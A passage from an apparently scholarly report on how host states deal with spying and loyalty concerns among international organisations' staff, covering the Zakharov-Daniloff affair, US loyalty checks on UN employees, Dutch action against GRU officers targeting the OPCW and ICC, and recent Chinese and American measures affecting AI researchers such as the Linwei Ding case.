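A week after Zakharov's arrest, Soviet security officers in Moscow arrested Nicholas Daniloff, the correspondent of the American magazine *U.S. News & World Report*, and accused him of espionage. American officials believed that the Soviet authorities had seized an innocent man to get Zakharov back. One official told the *Los Angeles Times* that they had "never in our wildest imagination" expected it, although the Soviet authorities had arrested an American businessman, Francis Jay Crawford, on currency charges three weeks after the arrests of Enger and Chernyayev. Crawford later received a suspended sentence and went home.

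Daniloff had no immunity, and the governments negotiated over the two men together. In mid-September both moved out of prison under guarantees that they would appear in court if asked. Secretary of State George Shultz described this as "an arrangement" and would not call it a trade (Los Angeles Times (1986)).

Both governments cared how the deal was described. A White House file in the Reagan Library records a warning to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, that no American president could agree to a direct exchange. Washington had said publicly that Zakharov was a spy and Daniloff was not, so swapping them would have treated them as equals. Under the solution recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, each government would release its prisoner, describe the release as an independent action and publish whatever it liked about the case.

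Daniloff left Moscow at the end of September. On 30 September a New York court accepted Zakharov's plea to all three counts and handed him over to the Soviet ambassador, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Zakharov could have received life imprisonment, but the judge gave him five years' probation and ordered him to leave the country within 24 hours. The same day, Shultz announced that the Soviet Union would let the dissident Yuri Orlov and his wife emigrate, and President Reagan announced a summit with Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland (the Los Angeles Times' *Zakharov Free, Flies Home; Iceland Summit Talks Set*).

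Zakharov went home because a powerful government wanted him back and had a prisoner to exchange. His status as a UN official did not help. An official from a small country, or one whose government did not care, would probably have served the sentence. This is a poor result for the UN, whose staff are supposed to depend on it for protection rather than on their home governments.

### Should the host state's courts decide?

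The objection to the American rulings is about their method, since few people would say that Enger's roadside collections were UN business. The host state's prosecutors choose the charge, its judges decide whether the charge describes official work, and the organisation may never be heard. No organisation lists a crime among its staff's duties, so if a judge only has to ask whether the offence is in the job description, the answer will always be no and immunity will never protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

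The danger is greatest for staff whose job is to gather information. A UN officer who monitors disarmament might receive a leaked military document and put it in a report, and a prosecutor could call that obtaining defence secrets. A judge who looked only at the name of the offence would let the case go ahead, while one who looked at what the officer did, and for whom, might well stop it. Lacey looked at the facts to some extent, noting the unexplained trips to New Jersey, but Rifkind hardly needed to.

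But an organisation with the last word on immunity could shield a real spy, out of embarrassment or under pressure from the spy's government. It also has no police to investigate the facts. American courts do give functional immunity some weight. *International organizations (immunities of)* reports that in 2010 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against the UN and several of its officials. The trial judge had found that their functional immunity covered employment disputes. This immunity seems to work best in civil cases about how officials did their jobs.

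The UN raised the objection at the International Court of Justice in a case about Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer and the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges. In 1995 he told a magazine that there were complaints of businesspeople manipulating the Malaysian courts. Two companies sued him for defamation, and three more suits followed. The Secretary-General found that he had spoken as rapporteur and was therefore immune. The Malaysian government did not pass the finding to its courts, which decided to consider his immunity together with the rest of the case. Meanwhile he received claims for legal costs of about $215,000.

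In *Immunity from Legal Process* (1999), the International Court of Justice gave the Secretary-General a "pivotal role" in assessing whether the UN's agents acted within their functions. A finding that they did creates a presumption that national courts may set aside only "for the most compelling reasons". The government must pass the finding on to its courts, which must decide on immunity before they hear the case itself. The UN had argued that only the Secretary-General, and not national courts, could decide whether an act was official. The UN body that requested the opinion had not asked about exclusive authority, and the judges left that question open.

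The opinion concerned an expert on mission in a civil case, while Enger was a staff member facing prison. But the judges wrote about the UN's "agents" in general, so their reasoning should also cover staff. They examined the Secretary-General's finding themselves before agreeing with it, and noted that rapporteurs commonly speak to the press. The presumption is therefore strong, but courts need not accept a finding that has no basis in the facts.

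This seems a better rule than either side's original position. It would not have protected Enger, because the Secretary-General made no finding in his favour, and the film of Navy documents in a juice carton would have given a court a very compelling reason to set one aside. It would have helped the imagined disarmament officer, whose employer could have told the judge at the start that reading leaked documents was part of the job.

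CERN is not part of the UN, so the opinion does not bind Switzerland. A Swiss judge could still apply its rule to fill the gap in CERN's agreement, which would make it hard to set aside the Director-General's view of whether a physicist's act was official.

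## American loyalty checks on United Nations staff

In the early 1950s the United States had a much wider effect on the UN's American staff, without arresting anybody, than its spying prosecutions ever had on the Soviet staff. A host state can influence who works for an organisation by giving its head damaging information about a person and making that information hard to ignore. The head then makes the decision, and because there is no trial, the host state doesn't need the organisation to waive the person's immunity.

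As host state, the United States controlled the territory around the UN headquarters in New York through its police, courts and visas. It also had the power over American staff that any state has over its own citizens, wherever they work.

### The secret arrangement of 1949

At first the American government stayed out of UN recruitment. When Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, asked it to help him find qualified Americans, it refused because it did not want to appear to influence his choice. That changed in the autumn of 1949, when the State Department began to worry about Communists on the staff. *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Matthews, 1953), sent to 62 American posts abroad, describes a secret arrangement with Lie under which the department commented adversely on some American employees and applicants.

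Secrecy rules kept the comments very short, so Lie could not judge how good the evidence was. He also believed he had no authority to dismiss anyone for being a Communist, so he had to find other grounds in the staff regulations. Later in 1953, State Department officials were still trying to find out how the arrangement had begun, and the department's historians found no record of it.

### The dismissals of 1952

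In the summer of 1952 a federal grand jury in New York, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, began investigating American Communists at the UN. Senate subcommittees held hearings on the same subject. Several UN employees refused to answer questions about Communist Party membership or espionage, citing their right under the Fifth Amendment to the American constitution not to give evidence against themselves. The grand jury indicted nobody, but it publicly criticized both the UN and the State Department.

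Lie asked three lawyers, an American, a Belgian and a Briton, what he could do. At the end of November they advised him to dismiss any American he had reasonable grounds to believe was, or was likely to be, engaged in subversive activities against the United States. They also thought he should dismiss staff who invoked the Fifth Amendment. A witness may invoke it only if a truthful answer could help to prove a crime, so they considered the claim itself damaging.

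Under American case law of the time, a witness who answered one question about party membership could lose the right to refuse further questions, including ones about friends. Some people therefore stayed silent to protect others.

Lie dismissed nine Americans with permanent contracts for claiming the privilege. He defended the decision in a General Assembly debate on 1 April 1953, recorded in the United Nations' *421st Plenary Meeting* (1953). He told the delegates that he had confidential information against all nine and that the State Department had previously commented adversely on five. He said he had offered to consider taking them back if they went through the American investigation, and that all had refused.

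Many temporary staff also left. Iraq's delegate said in the same debate that a committee appointed by Lie had reviewed about 400 temporary appointments and recommended ending 60. In another United Nations record, a delegate hostile to Lie put total dismissals in the previous year at about 200. Neither figure is limited to Americans or to loyalty cases.

The inquiries frightened the staff. The Harvard Crimson's *Plate Glass and Politics* described the Secretariat as "absolutely demoralized" and reported that the UN's legal counsel, Abraham Feller, had killed himself shortly before the wave of dismissals.

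### The FBI at the headquarters

Lie also let the FBI work inside the UN building, where it took staff members' fingerprints. Iraq's delegate accepted that the United States could investigate its own citizens, but called the FBI's presence in the building "truly outrageous", since the agents could have done the same work across the avenue. Henri Laugier (1953), a former senior UN official, made a similar complaint in the French newspaper *Combat*.

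Lie replied that he had let the FBI into the building to investigate the staff because a quick investigation would give the UN facts with which to answer the accusations. British and French police had already entered UN meeting places in London and Paris, but mostly to protect the delegates.

Entry here did not breach the premises' inviolability, because the person entitled to refuse it had agreed. The rule did hamper the FBI where it had no such consent. Papers Past's *Alleged Spy Dispute* reports that the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, told senators in November 1953 that his agents had no right to follow a suspect into the International Monetary Fund's premises and faced the same difficulty at the UN.

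### Executive Order 10422

President Harry Truman formalised the checks on 9 January 1953. His order used the procedures of Executive Order 9835, the 1947 programme that required investigations of all federal employees and the removal of any found disloyal (Handler 2026, *The Administrative Law of McCarthyism*). President Dwight Eisenhower abolished the 1947 programme in April 1953, so in June he created a separate panel for the UN checks, the International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board.

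The procedure, as set out in the amended text of the Office of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 10422* (1953), worked as follows:

1. The Secretary-General sent the State Department the name of every American whom the UN employed or was considering.
2. Investigators searched the files of the FBI, the civil service, military intelligence and other agencies.
3. If they found "derogatory information", the FBI carried out a full field investigation, which means interviewing people who know the person. In the 1950s and 1960s most professional recruits went through one whatever the files contained. The text has made it depend on the files since Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11890*, amended the procedure.
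4. If the FBI's report was unfavourable, the person received a written statement of the allegations and could ask for a hearing before the board, with a lawyer and witnesses. The board could hold back anything that affected national security.
5. The board sent an advisory opinion to the Secretary of State, who passed it on to the Secretary-General.

The board had to decide whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" to the American government. It could consider spying, sabotage, membership of certain organisations and "advocacy of revolution". The Secretary-General had to decide whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that the person was, or was likely to be, engaged in subversion. A person could fail the first test and pass the second. Matthews hoped that in practice the American information would settle both questions, and noted that two standards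 would help persuade other members that the United States was not destroying the Secretary-General's independence.

Formally, the Secretary-General could still hire or keep someone against the board's advice. But the board could send him damaging information at any stage, even before the person had a chance to reply, and a later hearing was unlikely to undo its effect on him.

### How many people failed

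Lie said in April 1953 that American agencies had investigated two thousand Americans. The order was then less than three months old, so few of them could have had a full field investigation under it.

In November 1953 the United Nations (1953) reported that it had received no opinions from the new board. The United States had sent it other information, such as convictions for ordinary crimes. A few other governments had also sent unfavourable information about their own nationals.

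Dismissals on the board's advice remained extremely rare. *Hinton v. Devine* (Troutman 1986), a judgment on the order, cites testimony to Congress that only one person had lost a job on loyalty grounds by 1963. The testimony also mentions "many instances" in which organisations had decided not to select an applicant on those grounds, and the UN did not put Americans on its payroll until their checks were complete. The order therefore mainly affected applicants, as France's background checks at ITER do. Rejected applicants had no contract to defend and might never learn why they were rejected.

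### The Tribunal's awards

Staff whom Lie had dismissed could appeal to the UN Administrative Tribunal, which hears disputes between the organisation and its employees. In August 1953 it decided 21 cases brought by Americans. Eleven won, nine lost, and one case had to go back to an internal appeals board.

The results depended mainly on the type of contract. Ten of the eleven winners had held permanent appointments, which the Secretary-General could end only on grounds listed in the staff regulations. Lie had called their refusal to testify serious misconduct, but he had also paid them termination indemnities, which the regulations forbade in such cases. The Tribunal took this as a sign that he had been unsure of his position. It also held that staff could properly invoke the Fifth Amendment in many situations, and rejected the three lawyers' view that the Secretary-General could go beyond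 the regulations.

Staff on temporary contracts had much less protection, because the Secretary-General could end their contracts at his discretion unless he had an improper motive. The only temporary employee to win did so because the Tribunal ruled that party membership alone could not justify dismissal. The judges also declined to decide whether an agreement between the Secretary-General and a member state was valid under the UN Charter, even if it had influenced a dismissal, so they did not review the secret arrangement of 1949.

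The Tribunal ordered the UN to take four people back. Dag Hammarskjöld, who had succeeded Lie in April, used his right under the rules to refuse, and in October the Tribunal awarded them money instead. The eleven awards ranged from $4,730 to $40,000 and totaled $170,730, on top of back pay. A Senate subcommittee promptly reopened its inquiry to ask how people who had invoked the Fifth Amendment could receive such sums.

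The United States did not want the UN to pay the Tribunal's awards. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it had the right to refuse. On 13 July 1954 the court answered, by nine votes to three, that it did not, and the UN then paid. The court reasoned that the Assembly had created the Tribunal as a true court, whose final judgments bound the UN as the employer. The Assembly could change the Tribunal's rules for the future but could not act as a court of appeal in cases already decided.

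The opinion protected the compensation awards, but none of the eleven returned to work under the Tribunal's orders. Hammarskjöld had also asked the Assembly for wider powers over staff, including a ban on political activity other than voting, and in December 1953 it agreed that he could dismiss even permanent staff for lack of integrity.

### The UNESCO cases

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, has its headquarters in Paris, so France is its host state, but the American loyalty board still questioned American officials there. In 1954 several of them refused to answer its questions or attend its hearings. UNESCO's Director-General, the American Luther Evans, declined to renew the contracts of four of them.

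The four went to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which also hears claims by CERN's staff, and won in 1955. An employer normally need not renew a fixed-term contract, but the judges held that Evans had misused this freedom. They reasoned that if he could penalise officials for not cooperating with one government's inquiry into their loyalty, officials of every nationality would have to fear being penalised over matters of conscience. UNESCO challenged the Tribunal's right to hear the cases, but the International Court of Justice upheld that right in October 1956.

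This was better protection than the UN's own temporary staff had received. Such protection would matter a good deal at a modern laboratory, where many researchers have short contracts.

### Nationality or territory

The UNESCO cases show that the checks also reached Americans working outside the United States. Executive Order 10422 applied to Americans at any organisation to which the United States belonged, if the organisation's head agreed. It did not apply to foreigners in New York, who made up 1,755 of the 3,356 staff at UN headquarters in autumn 1953. The State Department accepted that Communist governments would inevitably have Communists on the staff. A Polish Communist could therefore keep a UN job while an American lost one for refusing to say whether he was a Communist.

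The American government relied on its power over its own nationals rather than on its position as host. Hosting the UN even weakened that power in one respect. Alice Widener pointed out in *U.N. Judgment Day*, a 1953 pamphlet hostile to the UN, that other members could stop their citizens from travelling to New York by refusing them passports, but Americans did not need a passport to get there.

Lie's three lawyers had proposed giving the host state a special say over staff, including most foreigners. Lie told the General Assembly that he had not accepted this. He held that subversion against any member government was a breach of an official's duties, and that governments should send him facts rather than conclusions.

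As host, the United States could also put pressure on foreign staff in other ways. In a State Department memorandum, *Regulation of Movement of Persons Covered by Sec. 11*, Hickerson (1952) concluded that it could confine the UN's foreign staff to the headquarters district and its immediate surroundings. An immigration law passed the same year made foreign staff with permanent residence, 461 of them at headquarters, choose between that status and their UN privileges. Those who kept their residence had to pay American income tax but remained immune for official acts.

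Having the headquarters on its territory helped the United States in 1952, because the grand jury could summon people who lived in New York and the FBI could question them at work. But Lie found the information hard to ignore because of American money. The United States paid about 35 per cent of the UN's budget, and Matthews warned that if the General Assembly blocked the removal of "subversive" Americans, Congress might withhold that money or make it a crime for Americans to take UN jobs without clearance. He expected most members to support the lawyers' recommendations only if they became convinced that American support for the UN depended on it. A member that pays a large share of the budget can make such threats wherever the headquarters is.

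### How American courts ended the checks

David Ozonoff, an American doctor, passed a full loyalty investigation in 1970 before writing a monograph for the World Health Organization in Geneva. When he applied again, he was told he needed a new clearance, and he sued. The federal appeals court ruled in his favour in *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (Breyer, 1984).

The government argued that the order forbade nothing, since the board only gave advice and the organisation made the decision. Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, replied that a finding of doubt would very probably keep an applicant from getting the job, so anyone who wanted to work there would avoid saying things that might lead to such a finding. He held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, does not let the government deter citizens from speaking with terms as vague as "advocacy of revolution". The court limited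 its ruling to applicants to the World Health Organization and did not decide whether the president had the power to order such checks.

William Hinton, a farmer who had written several books on China, worked as a consultant on a grasslands project in Inner Mongolia for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. He received clearance in 1980, 1981 and 1982, but his 1983 request took about twenty months and he lost that year's contract. He returned to the project as an employee of the Chinese government instead.

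In April 1986 Judge Troutman struck down the entire order and barred its enforcement, which ended the checks. He found that almost every criterion was too vague or too broad, and that the procedure was unfair because damaging information could reach an employer before the person had a chance to answer it. He also objected to the government's claim that Americans at international organisations were "de facto" representatives of the United States. Under the UN Charter, staff do not represent any government. One government brief had argued that, without the checks, an organisation might be misled into thinking that a politically unsuitable American represented American interests on a balanced team.

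Both courts relied on the constitutional rights of American citizens rather than on the UN's independence or its staff's immunity. Those rights would not have protected an official whose own country ran similar checks and had no constitutional court to stop them.

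## Dutch intelligence and the international organisations in The Hague

Host states also use their police and intelligence services to protect the organisations on their territory. The Hague hosts the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the destruction of these weapons for 193 states and runs its own laboratory. It also hosts the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other grave international crimes. In 2018 and 2022 Dutch services stopped officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, from getting into the two organisations.

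### The hired car beside the OPCW

In April 2018 four GRU officers flew into Schiphol airport on diplomatic passports, hired a car and parked it at the Marriott Hotel, next to the OPCW's offices. The boot held equipment for breaking into wifi networks, and the antenna lay under a jacket on the rear shelf. On 13 April the Dutch military intelligence service (MIVD) stopped them while the equipment was running. The civilian intelligence service (AIVD) and a British service had helped. ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018) reproduces the Dutch defence ministry's press release, which gives these details.

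The antenna pointed at the OPCW, according to DutchNews.nl's *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). The men had 20,000 euros and 20,000 dollars in cash and a receipt for a taxi from GRU headquarters, and they tried to destroy their phones.

The GRU usually attacked from a distance. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that officers in Russia first tried to steal passwords with fake e-mails. If that failed, or if the stolen accounts gave too little access, a team travelled to the target and broke in through the wifi. Two of the four had allegedly done this in Lausanne in September 2016, when they used a hotel's network to get into the laptop of a Canadian anti-doping official. Equipment from the car had connected to the same hotel's wifi.

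The UK government's *Minister for Europe statement* suggests that the four were targeting two OPCW inquiries. The OPCW was checking Britain's analysis of the nerve agent that had poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former GRU officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, and was due to examine a chemical attack of 7 April in Douma, Syria. Russia had an obvious interest in both. The officers meant to go on to a Swiss laboratory in Spiez that analysed samples for the OPCW. According to Swissinfo's *GRU revelations shatter spies' code of silence*, they had train tickets from Utrecht to Basel for 17 April and printed maps of the Russian consulates in Bern and Geneva.

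Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the visit routine (NL Times' *Spies in Netherlands for "routine trip", Russia says* (2018)), which does not explain the antenna. The campaign continued after the expulsions. The UK government reported that in May GRU hackers sent OPCW employees e-mails impersonating the Swiss authorities.

### Why the Netherlands did not put them on trial

Dutch officers escorted the four out of the country the same day and kept their equipment. In December 2018 a member of parliament, Hanke Bruins Slot, asked why the government had not arrested them, prosecuted them or extradited them to the United States.

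The defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, answered that this had been a counter-intelligence operation, not a criminal inquiry, according to the record of the debate, the Tweede Kamer's *Spionage door Rusland*. The MIVD could not rule out serious harm to the OPCW, so it had to act quickly, and its director decided that disrupting the Russian operation was the fastest way to stop it. The Dutch intelligence services have no power to detain people. Bijleveld wanted to keep it that way, but said this did not explain why the men were not arrested.

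Bijleveld's answer explains why the MIVD acted that day, but not fully why the police did not arrest the four once the equipment was off. A trial could have exposed how the services knew about the operation, and Russia might have seized a Dutch citizen in return, as the Soviet Union seized the American journalist Nicholas Daniloff in 1986. She mentioned neither risk. She also did not cite diplomatic immunity, which a diplomatic passport does not by itself confer, as Valentin Gubitchev found in New York.

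American prosecutors charged the four and three other GRU officers on 4 October 2018, partly using information from the MIVD. As long as the men stay in Russia, the charges mainly limit where they can travel. The Dutch government published their names the same day to make it harder for them to work abroad, as Bijleveld wrote to parliament in the Ministerie van Defensie's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2018).

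The OPCW seems to have had little part in this. The Dutch foreign ministry briefed the OPCW's Director-General on 4 October, almost six months after the operation (OPCW, 2018). The OPCW's statement mentions no earlier briefing, although there may have been one. The OPCW had noticed more cyber activity since early 2018 and told its member states, but did not publicly accuse anyone. Russia is a member, so a public accusation would have been far more awkward for the OPCW than for the Netherlands.

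### The intern with a false name

In April 2022 a man posing as Viktor Muller Ferreira, a Brazilian born in 1989, flew to the Netherlands to start an internship at the ICC. The AIVD (2022) identified him as Sergey Cherkasov, a GRU officer born in 1985. It described him as an "illegal", an intelligence officer who lives under an invented foreign identity and hides every link with Russia.

The AIVD said he had built his cover over years. According to Meduza's *Russia wants a suspected spy back from Brazil* (2026), Dutch intelligence believed he had arrived in Rio de Janeiro as early as 2010. He then studied under the false name at Trinity College Dublin and at Johns Hopkins University in the United States. An ICC recruiter who checked his degrees would have found they were real.

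The Netherlands kept him out without a court:

1. The AIVD concluded that he was a threat to national security and told the immigration service so in an official report, known in Dutch as an *ambtsbericht*.
2. The immigration service refused him entry on these grounds and put him on the first flight back to Brazil.
3. The AIVD informed the ICC. Its public statement covers this in one sentence, without giving the date or what it told the court.
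4. On 16 June the AIVD published its account and a document that describes his cover identity.

The AIVD said that, as an intern, Cherkasov would have had access to the court's building and computer systems, and could have gathered information, recruited sources and perhaps even influenced criminal proceedings. The court was investigating possible war crimes by Russia in Ukraine and in the 2008 war in Georgia. The AIVD rated the threat as "potentially very high", which seems fair because a junior post gives access to colleagues and networks as well as to the intern's own files.

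Russia's foreign ministry accused the Netherlands of an "anti-Russian campaign", Reuters reported.

### Cherkasov in Brazil

Brazil arrested Cherkasov on his return, and a court convicted him of using forged documents. La Nación's *Brasil expulsará a ruso acusado de espionaje que detuvo en 2022* (2026) reports a 15-year sentence and Meduza a five-year one, probably because a court later reduced it. Prosecutors failed to prove that he had spied on government institutions or companies in Brazil.

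The United States asked for his extradition in 2023, and Brazil refused. Russia also wanted him, but claimed he was a heroin smuggler and not an intelligence officer. In July 2026 Brazil published an order that cleared the way for his return to Moscow (Petrov (2026), in *Brazil Clears an Alleged Russian Spy's Path Home. The US Objects*). Eckel, in *Brazil Orders Russian Man Who Spent Years As 'Deep-Cover' Agent*, attributes the order to a judge, while other reports describe a government order. The US State Department said it was "deeply concerned" (Rodrigues (2026), in *EUA reagem à decisão do Brasil de permitir retorno de espião*).

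Cherkasov was still in Brazil months later. At the end of August the Supreme Court asked the justice ministry for an explanation about his extradition (Rechmann, 2026, *STF cobra governo Lula sobre extradição de espião russo Sergey Cherkasov*). On 1 December Meduza, citing Bloomberg, reported that Russia was offering to exchange him for Letícia Villar, a Brazilian beach soccer player. Russian border guards had found 6.13 grams of hashish in her luggage in July 2025, and a court had sentenced her to more than five years in a penal colony.

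Refusing him entry protected the ICC immediately and put little burden on the Netherlands. But it left Brazil to deal with him, and Brazil could prove the forgery but not the spying.

### What an organisation cannot do for itself

The ICC and the OPCW can check references, guard their doors and secure their networks, but they have no intelligence service to find out that a supposed Brazilian graduate is a Russian officer, no partner services abroad to ask, and no border at which to turn him back. They cannot stop anybody outside their own premises. The Dutch government accepts that this gives it a special responsibility as host, and the OPCW's statement describes the Netherlands as "in charge of" protecting its headquarters.

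Neither operation needed the organisation's consent, because the MIVD acted in a hotel car park and the immigration service at the border, where the inviolability of the two headquarters did not apply. Immunity did not apply either, because Cherkasov had not yet started work.

The same procedure could keep out someone the host merely dislikes. Suppose the OPCW offers a job to an Iranian chemist who once worked at a military university. The AIVD writes a report, the immigration service refuses entry, and the OPCW is told that the chemist is a threat to national security. The OPCW usually can't find out whether the evidence is an intercepted call, a tip from an ally or just the name of the university.

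The organisation could protest against the refusal, and if its headquarters agreement promises easy entry for staff, as CERN's does, it could argue that the host has broken a treaty. But it would risk fighting to admit a spy, whereas accepting a mistaken refusal would lose it only one candidate among many. The host also has reason to prefer a refusal, since officials who let in a spy will have to answer for it, while nobody may ever notice that they excluded an innocent chemist.

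In one way, the host has more power at the Dutch border than at ITER, because the organisation has no decision to make, whereas ITER formally makes its own decision after a French background check.

The Cherkasov case gives only limited reassurance that exclusions are well founded. The accusation against him was unusually easy to check because it was mainly that he was using a false identity. The AIVD published the details, and a Brazilian court convicted him over his false documents. A scientist who travels under their own name and is suspected because of a friend or a former employer could not expect the suspicion to be tested in this way. Adlène Hicheur could not see his file even when he challenged his Swiss entry ban in court. Because most exclusions never become public, it is hard to tell how often they are mistaken. The AIVD issued 73 official reports in 2024, 17 more than in 2023,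 but that total covers all its work and does not show how many concerned international organisations.

The organisation also depends on the host to tell it about threats. In the 2018 debate the foreign minister, Stef Blok, said the government would decide case by case whether to expose an operation, because secrecy sometimes makes it easier to fight the next one. An organisation may therefore never learn that it was targeted.

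Protection may be weaker still when the spies work for the host's allies. Sadet Karabulut, an opposition member, reminded the two ministers that the United States had spied on the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency, as the former American intelligence contractor Edward Snowden had revealed. Blok replied that if the Netherlands caught an ally spying on its territory, it would object in unmistakable terms. That is a much milder response than expelling the spies and later publishing their names, as the government did with the four Russians. British intelligence had helped to stop the Russians, and it is hard to imagine the Dutch government treating British officers the same way.

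### Dutch measures since 2025

The main change is a new Article 98d of the criminal code, under which a person covertly involved with a foreign power can go to prison for up to eight years for deliberately acting in a way they know endangers certain interests. The bill published by the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024) lists these as including the security of the state, of its allies and of organisations under international law, as well as critical infrastructure, advanced technologies and people's safety. The draft's preamble, published on Overheid.nl, includes better protection of allies and international organisations among its aims.

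The law dates from 21 March 2025 and took effect by decree on 15 May 2025, according to the official gazette (Staatsblad, 2025). It also raises the maximum sentence for older espionage offences from six years to eight, and allows Dutch courts to try Article 98d offences committed abroad.

The new article fills a gap, because information stolen from the ICC or the OPCW need not be a Dutch state secret. It probably would not have led to a trial in 2018, when the MIVD put speed first. It should be more useful against an employee whom a foreign service has recruited. Functional immunity would probably not protect such a person. American judges held in cases involving the UN's Soviet staff that spying is not part of the job, and a Dutch judge would probably agree. The organisation might still have to waive its rights over documents and premises before prosecutors could use the evidence.

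The Dutch services have also protected international meetings. The AIVD (2026) reports that it carried out security screenings and cyber investigations for the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. The government expects the threat of espionage to last. Its *Dreigingsbeeld Statelijke Actoren 2025* (2025), an assessment of threats from other states, describes the threat from countries such as China, Russia and Iran as undiminished.

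### Whether the Netherlands has monitored their staff

The official accounts of the 2018 and 2022 cases do not describe Dutch intelligence intercepting an employee's communications. The ministry's letter about the 2018 OPCW case concerns four outsiders in a car, and the AIVD's statement about the 2022 ICC case concerns an intern who never reached the court.

Their silence is weak evidence in either direction, because Bijleveld told parliament that the government says nothing in public about its services' operations. The services have the legal means to monitor people. The interior minister authorises the AIVD's use of special powers, according to the annual report of the TIB, the independent commission that reviews such authorisations. In the debate, Blok defended the collection of intelligence for Dutch security under this system and mentioned no exception for international organisations.

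The Cherkasov case is the nearest thing to evidence. The AIVD investigated a man the ICC had already chosen as an intern, and it did not explain how it found him. An ally may have passed on his name, the service may have read his messages, or it may have checked a list of the court's incoming interns, in which case it checked every other intern on the list too.

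## What governments already do to AI researchers

Most people who build advanced AI work for private companies, which have no headquarters agreement, so the police don't need a Director-General's consent to enter their offices. Since 2025 both China and the United States have treated some of these people as a matter of national security. China has mainly tried to stop its own experts from leaving, while the United States has prosecuted theft and is now considering limits on who may do certain kinds of AI research.

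### Chinese limits on travel

The first reports came in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, released a model that rivalled the best American ones. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to travel to the United States. Officials reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might arrest an executive and use the case in negotiations. In March, the news site The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely, and that the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding passports.

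The claim about passports comes from one outlet's unnamed sources. It describes an action by an employer, High-Flyer, and it is unclear whether the government asked for it.

The travel limits are better supported. On 28 September 2026 Bloomberg, also citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese authorities had restricted foreign travel since the start of the year by leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the report, the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also need Beijing's permission for even a short trip. Two of Bloomberg's sources said officials had already told several specialists about the rule for families, and the government reportedly plans to restrict more people.

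Chinese officials became more worried after the American company Meta bought Manus, a maker of AI agents, for $2 billion. Manus had Chinese founders but had moved its headquarters to Singapore. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that China had barred two of the founders from leaving the country while regulators reviewed the sale. This report also relied on unnamed sources, and it is unclear whether the ban outlasted the deal.

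The fate of the deal is much better documented. By June Beijing had ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and the founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026)). In August Manus announced that it would operate independently again (CNA, *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026)). Moving the company to Singapore had not changed the founders' nationality, and whatever the exact terms of the exit ban, they could hardly ignore a government that could keep them in the country.

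China also imposed new general travel restrictions on 15 September 2026, including exit bans on citizens who endanger the country's "industrial or technological" security, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Pandey (2026), in *China Tightens Travel Rules, Imposes Exit Bans*, adds that the authorities may stop people who break technology export rules or take part in illegal activities abroad, and that analysts worry about how broad the rules are.

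The published rules are the best documented, but they cover less than the practice Bloomberg described. They allow an exit ban only if the authorities decide that a person is a danger. The executives on the reported list need permission to leave because of what they know, and their children need it because of who their parents are.

Working for an international organisation would probably not have helped any of them. A government can impose an exit ban without going to court, so functional immunity does not protect against it, and Switzerland's promise to let CERN's staff come and go does not bind China. Suppose a Chinese researcher at a laboratory in Geneva flies home to see their parents, and airport police stop the researcher from boarding the return flight. The laboratory can protest and, if China is a member, raise the matter in its council, but it can do little else because the researcher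 is a Chinese citizen in China.

If China hosted the project, a headquarters agreement could promise that staff may leave the country. The promise would give foreign staff some protection, because their governments would notice a breach. Chinese staff would have to rely on the organisation to enforce it against their own government.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, was a software engineer at Google in California. From May 2022 to April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material from Google's network to a personal cloud account, according to the trial evidence summarised in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The documents covered the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. They did not include the weights (numerical parameters)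 of a finished model.

While still at Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. He then founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan, and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Around the same time, he applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai city government, writing that he wanted to help China acquire internationally competitive computing power.

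The FBI arrested him in March 2024. Prosecutors eventually charged him with seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Both offences involve stealing a company's secrets, but economic espionage also requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. Each count of theft carries up to ten years in prison, and each count of economic espionage up to fifteen.

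In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of both offences. On 20 August a federal judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the conviction for theft (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and held that the evidence did not prove Ding had intentionally colluded with the Chinese government. His application to the Shanghai programme was apparently not enough to prove this. Ding is appealing against the theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

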